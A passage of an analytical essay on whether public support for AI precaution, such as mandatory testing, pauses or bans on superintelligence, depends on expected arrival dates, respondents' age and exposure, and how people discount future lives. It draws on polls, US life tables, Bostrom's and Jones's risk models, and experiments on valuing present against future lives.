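# Whether Public Support for AI Precaution Depends on Who Bears the Risk and When

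## The question and the concepts it needs

Advocates of artificial intelligence (AI) safety regulation want governments to test, slow or forbid the development of the most capable AI systems. Many of them assume that the public will want the same once people believe that such systems are near, or see that the systems could harm them or their children. Researchers can test this assumption, but only after separating several ideas that people conflate in everyday talk. Much of the relevant research is about climate change or job loss and applies to AI safety only by analogy.

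Campaigners who want a remote AI disaster to feel close might say "This could happen by 2030" or "This could happen to your children." These are different claims, though a listener may take them for the same message. The first gives a date but leaves open who would suffer, while the second identifies who would suffer but leaves the date almost entirely open, since a child born in 2020 may well be alive in 2100. (The period is much shorter for a listener of seventy-five whose children are fifty.) A parent who expects the disaster in 2060 will reject the first claim but may accept the second. Someone who expects a wave of AI fraud against pensioners before 2030 can accept the first without thinking that any child is in danger.

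Real campaigns divide in the same way. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, warns on its campaign page that such AI "could arrive before 2030", a line that gives a date but does not say who would be harmed. An advertisement in a series run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, in early 2026 names the young but gives no date. Its narrator asks whether "the next generation of Americans" will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their elders (The National, 2026). The advertisement also concerns a different harm, an impoverished childhood rather than a catastrophe, so comparing how well the two messages work would not isolate the effect of the date.

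### When AI arrives, when harm follows and whom it reaches

An AI timeline is a belief or forecast about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters may mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do; transformative AI, which changes the economy and society on a very large scale; or superintelligence. Two people who both answer "2030" may therefore be predicting quite different levels of capability.

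Harm from AI may also come at a different time from the arrival of AGI. Less capable systems can do damage before AGI exists, and a powerful system might run for decades before anything goes badly wrong. A person could therefore expect AGI soon and still regard the danger as distant.

Exposure is how much a person or generation stands to suffer from AI. It depends on whether they are alive when the harm comes and on the kind of harm. Automation threatens workers more directly than retirees, while human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. Given these differences, theories of self-interest and theories of concern for descendants make different predictions about people of different ages.

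Pollsters often ask about these beliefs in combination, or leave one of them out. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question covers everyone and gives no date, so a respondent thinking of 2029 and one thinking of 2150 can give the same answer. The same poll included a question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's "day-to-day lives", which is much more personal but also gives no date. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did set a horizon, asking about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, but an American may expect the nation to suffer while expecting to do well personally. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers asked separately how risky generative AI, the technology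 behind chatbots, is for society, for the average American and for the respondent. Only a set of questions like that can show whether people think of AI as a danger to themselves or mainly to others.

### Concern, support, salience and action

Even if a message persuades people that the harm is near, or that it will reach their families, its effect could stop at any of several points. Concern is worry about an outcome, while support is taking the side of a particular policy. A worried person may think the proposed law useless, or trust the companies more than the regulators. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, by Free Systems, relies on a similar distinction. In that essay, a "backlash" against AI requires concrete demands for punitive policies as well as bad feeling, and much has to happen before the feeling leads to the demands.

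Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, whichever side of it they take. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003) traces the word to research on voting, where it meant the importance voters attach to different issues when they judge candidates. In the standard model it describes, a voter compares her own position with the candidate's on each issue, multiplies each gap by the weight she gives that issue, and adds up the results. The weights sum to one. If she gives the cost of living a weight of 0.2 and AI a weight of 0.02, a disagreement over AI counts for a tenth as much as an equally large disagreement over the cost of living. She may therefore sincerely want superintelligence banned and still vote for a candidate who would allow it.

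Those weights are harder to measure than to define. Survey researchers usually ask people to name the "most important problem" facing the country, but Wlezien objects that the answers mix importance with how badly things are going. A voter who cares a great deal about national defence has little reason to name it when the country is secure and at peace. The answers are also relative, so AI could climb the list because inflation had fallen, even if nobody cared more about AI than before. According to Good Authority, a political science publication, researchers have no universally accepted way to measure issue importance.

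Action is what people do about an issue, such as voting on it, writing to a legislator, giving money or joining a protest. People who rank an issue high in a survey may do none of these. Leeper and Robison argue in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* that the importance people say they attach to an issue plays an insignificant role in how they vote. An advocate who wants a law passed needs some people to act, or at least needs politicians to expect them to, and a poll on concern doesn't measure either.

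### Precaution and cushioning

Precaution means accepting a drawback now, such as slower development, testing rules or a ban, to lower the chance of later harm from AI. Mandatory testing, the mildest of the three policies that come up most often, would require developers to show that their systems meet a safety standard, typically before release. Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans about such a rule and included the words "even if it slows down AI development" in the question. That clause makes it a question about precaution, because without a stated drawback, respondents can favor safety without considering what they would give up for it.

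A pause halts some part of AI development for a time, and proposals differ over what would end it. A 2023 open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the letter in a draft bill. A later proposal, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would instead stop advanced development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models.

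Their bill would also ban superintelligence outright, with prison terms of up to twenty years for people who evade the prohibition. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it covers much of what other people call AGI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology, have joined a call for a different kind of prohibition, one that governments could lift once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A poll respondent who favours "a ban" might have either version in mind, and might accept only one of them.

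Retraining programmes and a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, belong to a different category. They help people who lose out from AI development without changing its speed or safety. A worker who expects a machine to take her job in 2030, and who thinks nobody can stop it, might reasonably want the payment and see no point in a pause. A few policies, such as a tax on automation that funds retraining, both slow the spread of automation and help the people it harms. But most evidence about support for such help doesn't show whether people support precaution. A study which found that fear of job loss raised support for a basic income, for example, would not have measured support for AI safety regulation.

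### Discounting and psychological distance

Precaution asks people to pay now and benefit later, so a good deal depends on how much the later harm counts for them. Economists express this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a person counts a later outcome for less than the same outcome now. For a rate *r* and a delay of *t* years:

present weight = 1/(1+r)^t

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm in 2060, 34 years after 2026, has a weight of 1/(1.03)^34, so it counts for about 37% as much as the same harm in 2026. Because the reduction compounds, harms in the remote future count for very little. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Discounting for climate change* that at 3% or more, the weight is well below a tenth for anything over a century away.

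Greaves asks what discount rate governments ought to use, but her analysis also helps in studying the rate that people's choices imply, because it separates the reasons for discounting. One is pure time preference, which means counting well-being for less simply because it comes later. Another is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra unit of consumption will benefit them less. This second reason makes sense for a modest loss of income but fits extinction badly, since the people whose wealth was supposed to justify the discount would not exist. People may also give a distant harm little weight because they doubt it will ever happen, which is a judgement of probability. A discount rate inferred from survey answers can easily reflect all three.

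Delay is also separate from generation. Imagine a harm in 2060 that could fall either on someone who is now five or on someone born in 2045. The delay is the same, so the formula gives both victims the same weight. A respondent who still cares less about the person not yet born is applying intergenerational discounting, which means giving less weight to harm or benefit because it falls on people who live later. Policy-makers commonly assume that the public does this heavily. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* examines that assumption with a British survey. Exposure is separate from both delay and generation. A purely selfish woman of eighty could have a discount rate of zero and still be indifferent to a harm in 2060, because she does not expect to be alive then.

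Psychologists approach nearness from another side. Psychological distance is how remote something feels, and Trope and Liberman, in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), measure it from the self in the here and now. They distinguish four kinds:

- distance in time, as between next year and 2060;
- distance in space, as between one's own town and another continent;
- social distance, as between one's daughter and a stranger;
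- hypotheticality, or how unlikely the thing seems.

"By 2030" shortens distance in time, and "your children" shortens social distance. But both of the campaigner's sentences use the word "could", so they do little to reduce hypothetical distance, which is how unlikely the event seems. That may be the distance that matters for a listener who regards AI disaster as science fiction.

Trope and Liberman used these terms to build a larger theory that people think about distant things more abstractly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in 27 countries and regions in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* and found only limited support. The four distances are still useful for describing what a message is meant to change, but they do not by themselves give a reason to expect that the change will make anyone favour a law.

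### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a poll showed that people who expect AGI by 2030 favour regulation more than people who expect it in 2060. Expecting AGI sooner might have led them to want regulation. Or people who already distrust AI companies might seek out alarming forecasts and believe them. A third factor could also produce both views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) lists several candidates, including people's broader beliefs about AI's effects on society, their politics, and the information they come across. For example, someone who reads about AI every morning will see early forecasts and arguments for regulation in the same articles.

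Finding no correlation would be just as hard to interpret. AI enthusiasts often have short timelines, but so do many of the people most frightened of AI, so their opposing views could cancel out in an average. A pollster can adjust for influences such as news habits or party, but only if the questionnaire covered them.

A survey experiment avoids much of this problem by randomly assigning the text each respondent reads. People who follow the news closely and partisans are then spread roughly evenly across the groups. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, random assignment allows researchers to treat the difference between groups as the effect of the text plus some random noise. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used this design to study AI timelines. According to UC Merced (2025), they randomly assigned American adults to a control group or to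 a text that placed job loss from transformative AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

Even with random assignment, a text can change beliefs other than the one its author had in mind. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show that people who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about other facts. For instance, readers who learn that a country is a democracy also change their guess about where it is. Similarly, a reader who sees "2026" may infer that the technology is more powerful than she had thought, that it is too late for any law to help, or that the source is not to be trusted. Any of these inferences could raise or lower her support for regulation, and researchers would attribute the change to the date.

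Part of the remedy is to measure how people's beliefs change after reading, as *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) recommends. If support for regulation does not change, the researcher can ask respondents about their own timelines to learn whether they dismissed the date or accepted it and did not care. To separate the effect of the date from that of the victims in the campaigner's two sentences, a researcher would need four texts, each combining an early or a late date with either the reader's own children or strangers as the victims.

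Even a well-designed experiment has limits. A paragraph on a screen is a weak influence, and respondents may already have seen the same forecast so often that reading it again has little effect. EGAP also cautions that effects found in a survey may not carry over outside it. This is a serious gap for AI regulation, because people give up time or money when they vote or donate but almost nothing when they answer a questionnaire.

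## What theory predicts for people of different ages

An experiment that varies the arrival date of AI can separate rival theories only if they predict different results. Most of the theories fit into one comparison. A person supports a precaution when its cost today is smaller than the harm she expects it to prevent, counting harm to herself, to her family and to people who live later. She may give each group a different weight and a different discount rate. For each group:

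value of protection = d × w × s × L / (1 + r)^t

Here *d* is how much the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, *w* is how much she cares about the group, and *s* is the chance its members will be alive when the catastrophe comes. *L* is what they would lose, *r* is the discount rate she applies to them, and *t* is the number of years until AI arrives. She adds the three results and compares the total with the cost.

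This calculation helps show where a date could matter, although nobody does it while answering a poll. A nearer date reduces *t*, so discounting shrinks the harm less. It also raises *s*, because more of the people alive now will still be alive then.

### Two ages and two dates

Suppose that transformative AI will arrive in either 2030 or 2060, with a 5% chance of killing everyone when it does. How much the date matters to an American aged 25 or 70 depends on their chances of living that long. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) estimates how many of 100,000 babies would survive to each age if the death rates of 2024 applied throughout their lives. By this estimate, 98,541 would reach 25, 98,027 would reach 30 and 88,595 would reach 60. At older ages, 78,082 would reach 70, 70,090 would reach 75 and only 2,116 would reach 100.

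The chance of living from one age to a later one is the number of survivors at the later age divided by the number at the earlier age. If 2030 is about five years away and 2060 about thirty-five, the 25-year-old has a 99.5% chance of living to 2030 and an 89.9% chance of living to 2060. The 70-year-old has an 89.8% chance of living to 2030. She would be 105 in 2060. Only 2.7% of 70-year-olds reach 100, and those who do live another 2.2 years on average.

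| | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2060 | Effect of the nearer date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25: chance of dying in the catastrophe | 4.97% | 4.50% | +0.5 points |
| Aged 70: chance of dying in the catastrophe | 4.49% | under 0.1% | +4.4 points |
| Aged 25: expected years of life lost | 2.5 | 1.1 | +1.4 years |
| Aged 70: expected years of life lost | 0.6 | almost 0 | +0.6 years |

Moving the date of the catastrophe from 2060 to 2030 raises the older person's risk of dying in it about nine times as much as the younger person's. If people respond to that risk, an earlier date should increase support for precaution mainly among older people. Self-interest therefore predicts that younger people will be more cautious than older people when the date is 2060, because the risk then falls mainly on the young, and that this gap will close as the date moves toward 2030, when both groups face nearly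 the same risk.

The prediction changes if people count years of life instead. Someone who dies at 30 loses about 50 years on average, and someone who dies at 75 loses 12.5. The younger person therefore loses more than twice as many expected years from the nearer date. Discounting future years at 3% reduces the two losses to roughly 0.8 and 0.4 years, but the younger person's is still larger. As a share of the life each person has left, however, the older person loses more, at 3.5% against 2.6%. The familiar claim that self-interest makes the old most sensitive to timelines therefore holds if respondents ask "Will I be around for this?" but not if they count life-years, as health economists do. Survey respondents seem more likely to ask the simpler question.

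The result changes again if people care about their descendants. Suppose the 70-year-old cares about a five-year-old grandchild exactly as much as about herself, and the child has a 97% chance of living to 40. The sum of their chances of dying in the catastrophe is about 9.5% if AI arrives in 2030 and 4.9% if it arrives in 2060. The later date removes almost all of the danger to the grandmother, but only about half of the combined danger. Caring about descendants therefore gives older people a reason to support precaution even when they expect AI to arrive after their own deaths.

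An altruist who counts everyone equally and does not discount has even less reason to react to the date. With *r* at zero, a harm has the same weight in 2030 as in 2060, and people will be alive to suffer it in either year. (Extinction in 2030 would also eliminate thirty more years of human life than extinction in 2060, but that is a small addition if humanity would otherwise last many thousands of years.) An altruist with a discount rate of 3% would give a harm in 2030 about 2.4 times the weight of the same harm in 2060, whether the altruist was 25 or 70. A timeline effect of similar size at every age would therefore fit discounting better than self-interest. Choice experiments can measure how steeply people actually discount later lives.

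### When AI also brings benefits

An older or sick person may hope that AI will speed up medicine, so a delay could deprive her of treatment she needs. The survival chance *s* multiplies this benefit just as it multiplies the harm. A 70-year-old has roughly a nine-in-ten chance of living to see AI that arrives in 2030 and almost no chance if it arrives in 2060, so the nearer date raises both the benefit and the harm she can expect. If the expected benefit is large enough, a nearer date could turn her against precaution.

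The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out how strong that hope could be. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal. In the simplest model people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once still raises life expectancy if:

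(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit is this high mainly because the calculation assumes 1,400 years of life if AI succeeds. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%. With the same 20-year gain, the American life table gives a limit of 27% for a 25-year-old, who has 55 years left on average, and 56% for a 70-year-old, who has 16.

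A choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a price, because some people die before the cure arrives. Let *p* be the risk today, *k* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m0* and *m1* the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay in years is:

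t* = (1/k) × ln[ p × (m0 + k) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is one or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Suppose that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and the risk starts at 50%. Bostrom's average person should then wait about nine years. With the remaining years from the life table, the best delay is about twelve years for the 25-year-old and three for the 70-year-old. These figures treat the yearly chance of death as constant, but it rises with age, so the younger person could wait longer. With a starting risk of 5%, as in the example above, all three should want an immediate launch.

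Long delays are rarely the best choice in Bostrom's more elaborate models. Discounting at 3% usually makes waiting more attractive because it reduces the value of centuries of later life, although it can make waiting less attractive if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. He finds that a pause of months or a few years is often worthwhile at that stage. In a version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. An older person who reasoned this way might support mandatory testing but oppose a long pause. This is one reason for pollsters to ask about the two separately.

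Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. But their survey answers may not follow their interests, since they may judge the risk differently, misunderstand what would benefit them or worry about a grandchild. Bostrom guesses that the effects of family affection roughly cancel out, with grandparents wanting delay for the sake of the young and younger people wanting an earlier launch for the sake of their parents.

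*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong objections. One reader on LessWrong replied that ordinary people want more than extra years of life, such as happy children. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, so at least one person in late middle age sees a near date for superintelligence as a reason against acceleration. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the analysis and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could do harm, such as pushing development into military programmes or less cooperative countries.

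In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from economic growth and finds that longer lives matter just as much. He considers a society that can raise its consumption by 10% a year by running an advanced AI, but faces a small yearly risk of extinction if it does. The society should keep running the AI as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts that value at about six in the United States today. If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is ten and the society should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is five and it should stop at once.

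In the 1% case, how long the society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the value declines slowly (logarithmic utility), the society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it declines faster, as many economists consider more realistic, the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction.

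Jones then treats the decision as a single gamble and calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting. Under the steeper decline, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, just short of the 5% in the worked example. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. More income does little for people who are already rich, but extra years of life directly offset the years that extinction might take away.

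Everyone in Jones's model faces the same death rate, so it cannot directly predict how older and younger people differ. It does suggest that poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because extra income is worth more to them. To extend the model to age, one must assume that medical progress is worth most to people who will soon need it. That assumption is reasonable for a cure for heart disease, but less clearly so for a therapy that only slows ageing from youth onwards.

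Jones also leaves out the option to wait, but notes that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds a choice to pause and some growth without AI, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. By contrast, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), people who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. A campaign that gets people to think about their own prospects might therefore make some of them less cautious.

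### How much concern for living people can justify

A self-interested person who opposes delay might still want governments to spend money on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more than they do, even if future generations count for nothing. They consider a ten-year American programme, costing less than $400 billion, against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

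That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit, roughly $517 billion, exceeds the cost of the whole programme.

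The argument depends on how much the programme would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend 0.1 points as a conservative estimate but do not measure the reduction. If the true figure were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to living Americans would be less than the $400 billion cost under these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the total benefit more than five times the cost.

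Concern for living people is a much stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s than one in the 2060s. If the benefit came after 35 years instead of ten, discounting at 7% would shrink the $1.27 trillion to about $119 billion, well below the cost. At 3% it would be about $450 billion, but many of the people saved have not been born yet.

The argument also does not extend easily to a pause, since someone could accept the whole case for spending and still vote against slowing AI. The programme allots at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, for research and work on better rules and institutions. Shulman and Thornley say that very cautious regulation of technology could burden living people, who might miss out on new products and cures.

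Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar case for AI alone. American policy-makers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's main example is a 1% risk of extinction ten years away, which spending could cut by half. A society that cared nothing for future generations should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing that risk. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the figure to 29.5%. In simulations that varied the assumptions, the best amount for a society that ignored future generations averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly when the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

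These calculations show what would benefit people, which may differ from what they will demand. Shulman and Thornley point out that a safer world is in most people's interest, but that anyone who works for it bears much of the burden and receives only a small part of the benefit. Self-interest could therefore lead people to support precaution in a poll but take very little political action.

### Less time to prepare

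A nearer date also leaves less time to prepare, which matters even to someone who does not discount the future or care about surviving personally. In Jones's spending model, a society that faces the risk in five years should spend 16.9% of GDP a year on reducing it, compared with 10.2% if the risk is twenty years away. The society with less time still ends up with a higher remaining extinction risk, 0.78% against 0.62%, because it has fewer years to invest.

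The worked example left out this effect because it fixed the risk at 5% for both dates. Suppose instead that the risk would be 20% if AI arrived today, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk would fall to about 12% after five years and to 0.5% after thirty-five. The altruist with a discount rate of zero, who had almost no reason to react to the date when the risk was fixed, now has a very strong one.

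Voters who expect AI to arrive later can also wait before acting. Someone who expects AI in 2060 can reasonably oppose a costly law in 2026, because by 2040 she may know whether the danger is real and which rules would reduce it. If she expects AI in 2030, she gains much less by waiting. Waiting is also less useful if a treaty would take decades to negotiate, or if AI companies might become too powerful to regulate in the meantime. A similar argument supports delaying AI itself, since a society can still launch a postponed system but cannot undo an extinction. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that adopting a powerful new technology more slowly can be best when its harms are hard to reverse.

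But a very near date could also reduce support, because a respondent who thinks a law would come too late sets its *d* at zero. She might still favour an emergency pause but lose interest in a ten-year research programme. The argument from preparation predicts different effects for quick and slow policies, which could cancel out if a researcher combined them in a single score.

### Why nearness may work in either direction

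Many campaigners expect nearness simply to make the danger feel real. They might look for support in construal level theory, Trope and Liberman's account of how psychological distance affects thought. It holds that people construe, or picture, distant events in terms of their general meaning and near ones in terms of practical detail. Someone moving to another city in five years might think of it as a fresh start, but if the move were next week they would be thinking about boxes, keys and a van. People therefore pay more attention to whether a goal is worth having when it is distant, and to whether it is feasible when it is near.

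The theory makes no single prediction about AI. A catastrophe in 2030 may be easier to picture than one in 2060, including the hospital whose systems fail and the people who depend on it. But a law that must take effect before 2030 is also easier to picture, with its inspectors, its loopholes and the products it would delay. Because a catastrophe in 2060 is vaguer, some people may rely more on the principle that nobody should gamble with human survival, while others may fall back on the principle that governments should leave inventors alone.

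The theory suggests that general values should predict people's answers better when the date is distant, and views about practical costs should do so better when it is near. This prediction is tentative because Calderon and colleagues found limited support for the theory.

Events could also make the danger more concrete. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher thinks that people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but that closer to the threshold they will only need to look at what existing systems can do. If so, reading a forecast in a survey would be a poor substitute for seeing those systems. An experiment might find that dates have no effect even though public opinion later shifts as AI advances.

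### Rival predictions

Several of these theories predict that support for precaution will rise as the expected date moves nearer, so a rise alone would not show which theory is right. Differences between groups of people and between policies are more informative.

| Theory | Predicted effect of moving arrival from 2060 to 2030 | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, judged by the chance of dying | Support rises | The rise is much larger among the old |
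| Self-interest, judged by years of life lost | Support rises | The rise is larger among the young |
| Self-interest with large medical benefits | Support for delay falls among people who hope to benefit | Old and ill people oppose a long pause but may accept testing |
| Concern for children and grandchildren | Support rises less in proportion | Older people with young relatives support precaution even for 2060 |
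| Altruism without discounting | No change from discounting | Age makes no difference |
| Altruism with discounting | Support rises | The rise is similar at every age |
| Less time to prepare and no option to wait | Support rises for quick measures but may fall for slow ones | Belief that a policy can still work matters more than age |
| Construal level theory | No fixed direction | Values matter more for 2060 and practical costs matter more for 2030 |

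## How people choose between present and future lives

How steeply an altruist discounts other people's future lives largely determines whether an earlier arrival date for AI matters to her. Researchers have tried to measure this discounting by asking people to choose between saving some lives now and saving others later. Their experiments mostly concern pollution, illness or unnamed dangers, and none measured support for AI regulation.

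### How many later lives equal one today

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. In one version of their question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one saving the 100 and the other saving the 200. Interviewers then repeated the question to most respondents, raising the number of later lives for those who had chosen the present and lowering it for those who had chosen the future. The researchers used the answers to estimate how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today.

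| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

(These rates compound continuously, so they are slightly lower than the equivalent yearly rates.)

No single discount rate fits these answers. At the five-year rate, saving one life today would be worth saving about 20 million lives a century from now, whereas the answers put the figure at 44. People discount most steeply over the first few decades, when most AI timelines fall. If they discounted deaths from AI in the same way, a death in five years would count more than two and a half times as much as a death in 25 years.

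Respondents were also sharply divided, which the medians do not show. Almost half (47%) preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 people in 100 years, while about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

Older respondents discounted future lives more. At delays of 25 years or longer, each extra ten years of age added about 0.7 percentage points to the discount rate. This fits the self-interest theory. But the 40% of respondents in the national survey who said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families were no more likely than the others to choose to save present lives.

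Having children under 18 at home also raised the discount rate by about 1.5 points at the longer delays, but had no clear effect at five or ten years. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, but expect them to look after themselves as adults. If so, being a parent does not necessarily make someone more concerned about a disaster in 2060.

In the same surveys, the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old equivalent to saving about seven 60-year-olds. Counting deaths would give a ratio of one to one, and counting years of life lost would give only about three to one. Older respondents favoured the young as strongly as younger respondents did.

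### Changing the question changes the answer

Cropper and colleagues asked people in the Washington area who always chose to save lives today why they did so. About 32% said that one should live day by day, and only 6.5% said that the life saved might be their own or a relative's. 31% said that technological progress would provide a way to save the future victims, and another 15% said that the future was uncertain. Nearly half of this group therefore doubted that the later programme was needed or would work. A respondent who valued all lives equally, but gave the later programme a one-in-six chance of saving anyone, would give the same answer as the median respondent when the delay was 25 years.

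In 2003 Frederick compared seven ways of asking about present and future lives, and the discount rate varied widely between them. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* describes one version, in which registered voters and students chose between two programmes that would each save 300 people. One would save all 300 in the respondents' own generation, and the other would save 100 in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Four in five chose the equal split.

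This is hard to reconcile with the earlier surveys. If each generation comes 25 years after the last, the median respondent of 1990 would value the equal split at only about 126 present lives (100 now, 17 for the 100 saved in 25 years and 9 for the 100 saved in 50), far fewer than the 300 the other programme would save. Either most of Frederick's respondents did not discount later lives, or they thought it unfair to leave two generations with nothing. Frederick's question also mentions children and grandchildren, whereas the pollution question describes strangers.

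| Study | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | 100 lives now, or 200 in 25 years (number then varied) | One life now equalled six later |
| Cropper and colleagues | 100 lives now, or 7,000 in 100 years | 47% chose now |
| Frederick | 300 lives in own generation, or 100 in each of three generations | 80% chose the equal split |
| British survey | Three policies that divided benefits differently between three generations | Only a minority chose the one that most favoured their own |

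The British survey had nearly 10,000 respondents, and the result was the same for saving lives as for preventing floods.

Frederick suspected that some questions push people towards discounting. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues explain in *How to measure discount rates?* that a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later suggests that later lives should count for less, since otherwise there would be little point in asking. A "matching" question avoids this hint by asking people for the number that would make the two options equal. Frederick found lower discount rates with matching.

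Hardisty and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked people about a $300 rebate from their city. For gains, choice questions gave median discount rates roughly two to three times as high as matching did, using the researchers' preferred formula. But people found choice questions easier to understand, and their answers better predicted real behaviour such as smoking, so matching is not necessarily more accurate. Respondents also discounted financial losses less than gains. That could matter for AI precaution, which aims to avoid a loss, although a smaller rebate is very different from a catastrophe.

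### Attaching a probability to a future life

If doubt explains part of the discounting, one remedy is to state the odds in the question. Law et al. (2024) did this in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, a set of six studies with 5,095 Americans. They preregistered all six, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first study, 246 people made 44 choices between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people in a future generation with a stated certainty. The certainty ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and the ten people lived 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. If someone chose the present person at 70% certainty but the future people at 80%, the researchers put her switching point at 75%. Someone who counted every life equally and wanted to save the most lives on average would switch at about 10%, because a one-in-ten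 chance of saving ten people is worth one life.

People chose the future group more often as certainty rose, and they required more certainty the further away the group was. But the second finding comes from only 64 of the 246 participants, because the researchers left out anyone who always chose the same option or switched back and forth.

The next two studies made both options uncertain. Participants compared a 50% chance of saving one person today with a varying chance of saving either one future person (489 participants) or ten (499 participants). The table gives the average chance of saving future lives at which the two options seemed equally good.

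| Distance of the future people | Certainty required to save one | Certainty required to save ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 years | 60.1% | 56.6% |
| 10,000 years | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| 100,000 years | 65.5% | 62.7% |

When the choice is between one present life and one future life, a person living 100 years from now counts for about 86% as much as a person today (50 divided by 58.4), and a person living 100,000 years from now counts for 76% as much. These participants seem to have given future people less weight as a group, without paying much attention to the number of years. The median answer to Cropper's question implies a much lower weight, about 2%, for a person living 100 years from now.

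The averages leave out people who never switched, including anyone who always saved the present person, so they probably understate discounting in the full sample. They also depend on which person's chance varied. When the future person's chance was fixed at 50% and the present person's varied, a life in 100 years counted for only 73% as much as one today, and a life in 100,000 years for 44%.

Participants also paid little attention to how many people they could save. Someone who counted lives equally would need a 5% chance of saving ten people to match a 50% chance of saving one. Participants required a 51.8% chance of saving ten people 100 years in the future, less than seven points below what the other sample required for a single person. This suggests that pointing out how many people may live in the future may not win much support for AI safety.

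Law et al. conclude that uncertainty counts more heavily against future lives than against present ones. They also consider the simpler explanation that people value future lives less to begin with and so want better odds before helping. People's choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Does doubt reduce concern, or concern reduce doubt?

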